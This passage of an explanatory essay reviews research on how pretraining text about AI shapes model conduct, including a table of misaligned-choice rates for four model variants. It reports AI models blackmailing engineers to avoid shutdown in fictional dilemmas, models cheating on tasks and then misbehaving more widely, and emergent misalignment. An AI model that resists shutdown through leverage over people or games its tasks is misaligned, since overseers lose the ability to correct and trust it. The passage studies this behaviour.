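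In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) went further and trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text after a filter had removed most material about AI, including villains such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

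The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. They based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles and similar sources, and wrote the synthetic documents around those scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching synthetic documents. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

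| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and only their effect carried over to the textbook scenarios. The bad examples had a small effect. A model choosing between two actions at random would pick the misaligned one half the time, so a rate of 51% doesn't show a strong preference for misaligned actions. On average, the added stories removed the ordinary model's slight preference for good conduct.

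The filtered model behaved better than the ordinary one, which suggests that web writing about AI makes models behave somewhat worse. However, the filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, so the difference isn't purely the effect of writing that portrays AI as evil.

Tice and colleagues then trained all four models in the same way to act as assistants. With a system prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on the extra bad stories did better than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But some of the harm lasted when they added the bad stories only near the end of the base model's training.

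The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run per version. Choosing an action from a list is also very different from threatening a user over several turns. But the experiment measures a change in what a model does when prompted only to be an AI assistant, which neither the Llama demonstration nor the Sydney corpus does.

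Better default conduct did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that all four of Tice and colleagues' versions showed the effect after such training, including the one that had behaved best beforehand. It also cites a replication attempt that found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 publicly available models.

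Emergent misalignment may bring out characters that a model already knows. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reviews evidence from Hubinger, who had written about Bing's misalignment in 2023, that the effect is linked to features inside the model that represent misaligned personas. It also describes an Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which standard training made a model safe in ordinary chats, but the model still misbehaved when it carried out tasks by itself. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers used additional documents to break the connection between cheating on tasks and being bad in general. If this is right, a hostile character could become more likely to appear without anyone mentioning its name, though none of this work identifies the character as Sydney.

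Anthropic applied the same reasoning to its own products in May 2026. A year earlier, its researchers had found that models from several companies, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) returned to the problem, and Anthropic's public summary of the same name gave two possible causes. Later training might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or the behaviour might have come from the pretrained model and later training failed to discourage it enough. Anthropic now believes that the pretrained model was largely responsible.

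Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* quotes Anthropic as tracing the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, gives much the same account. The remedy included training on synthetic stories in which an AI acts ethically, which fits Tice and colleagues' finding that adding good examples helps more than removing bad ones. But such stories could help whatever the cause, and would probably have improved Claude's conduct even if it had learned blackmail from novels about human criminals.

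Accounts of Sydney could be at most a small part of the text that Anthropic blames. Suppose the web held 100,000 pages about Sydney, each 1,000 tokens long. That would be 100 million tokens, or about 0.0007% of the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3.1. Tice and colleagues' bad stories made up 1% of their training data, roughly 1,500 times that share, and raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points on one set of questions and not at all on the other. A model can learn to imitate Sydney from far less than 1% of its training data, as Llama's rant about Roose shows. But none of these experiments tested text about Sydney by itself, so they don't show whether so little text could noticeably change how a model behaves as an ordinary assistant.
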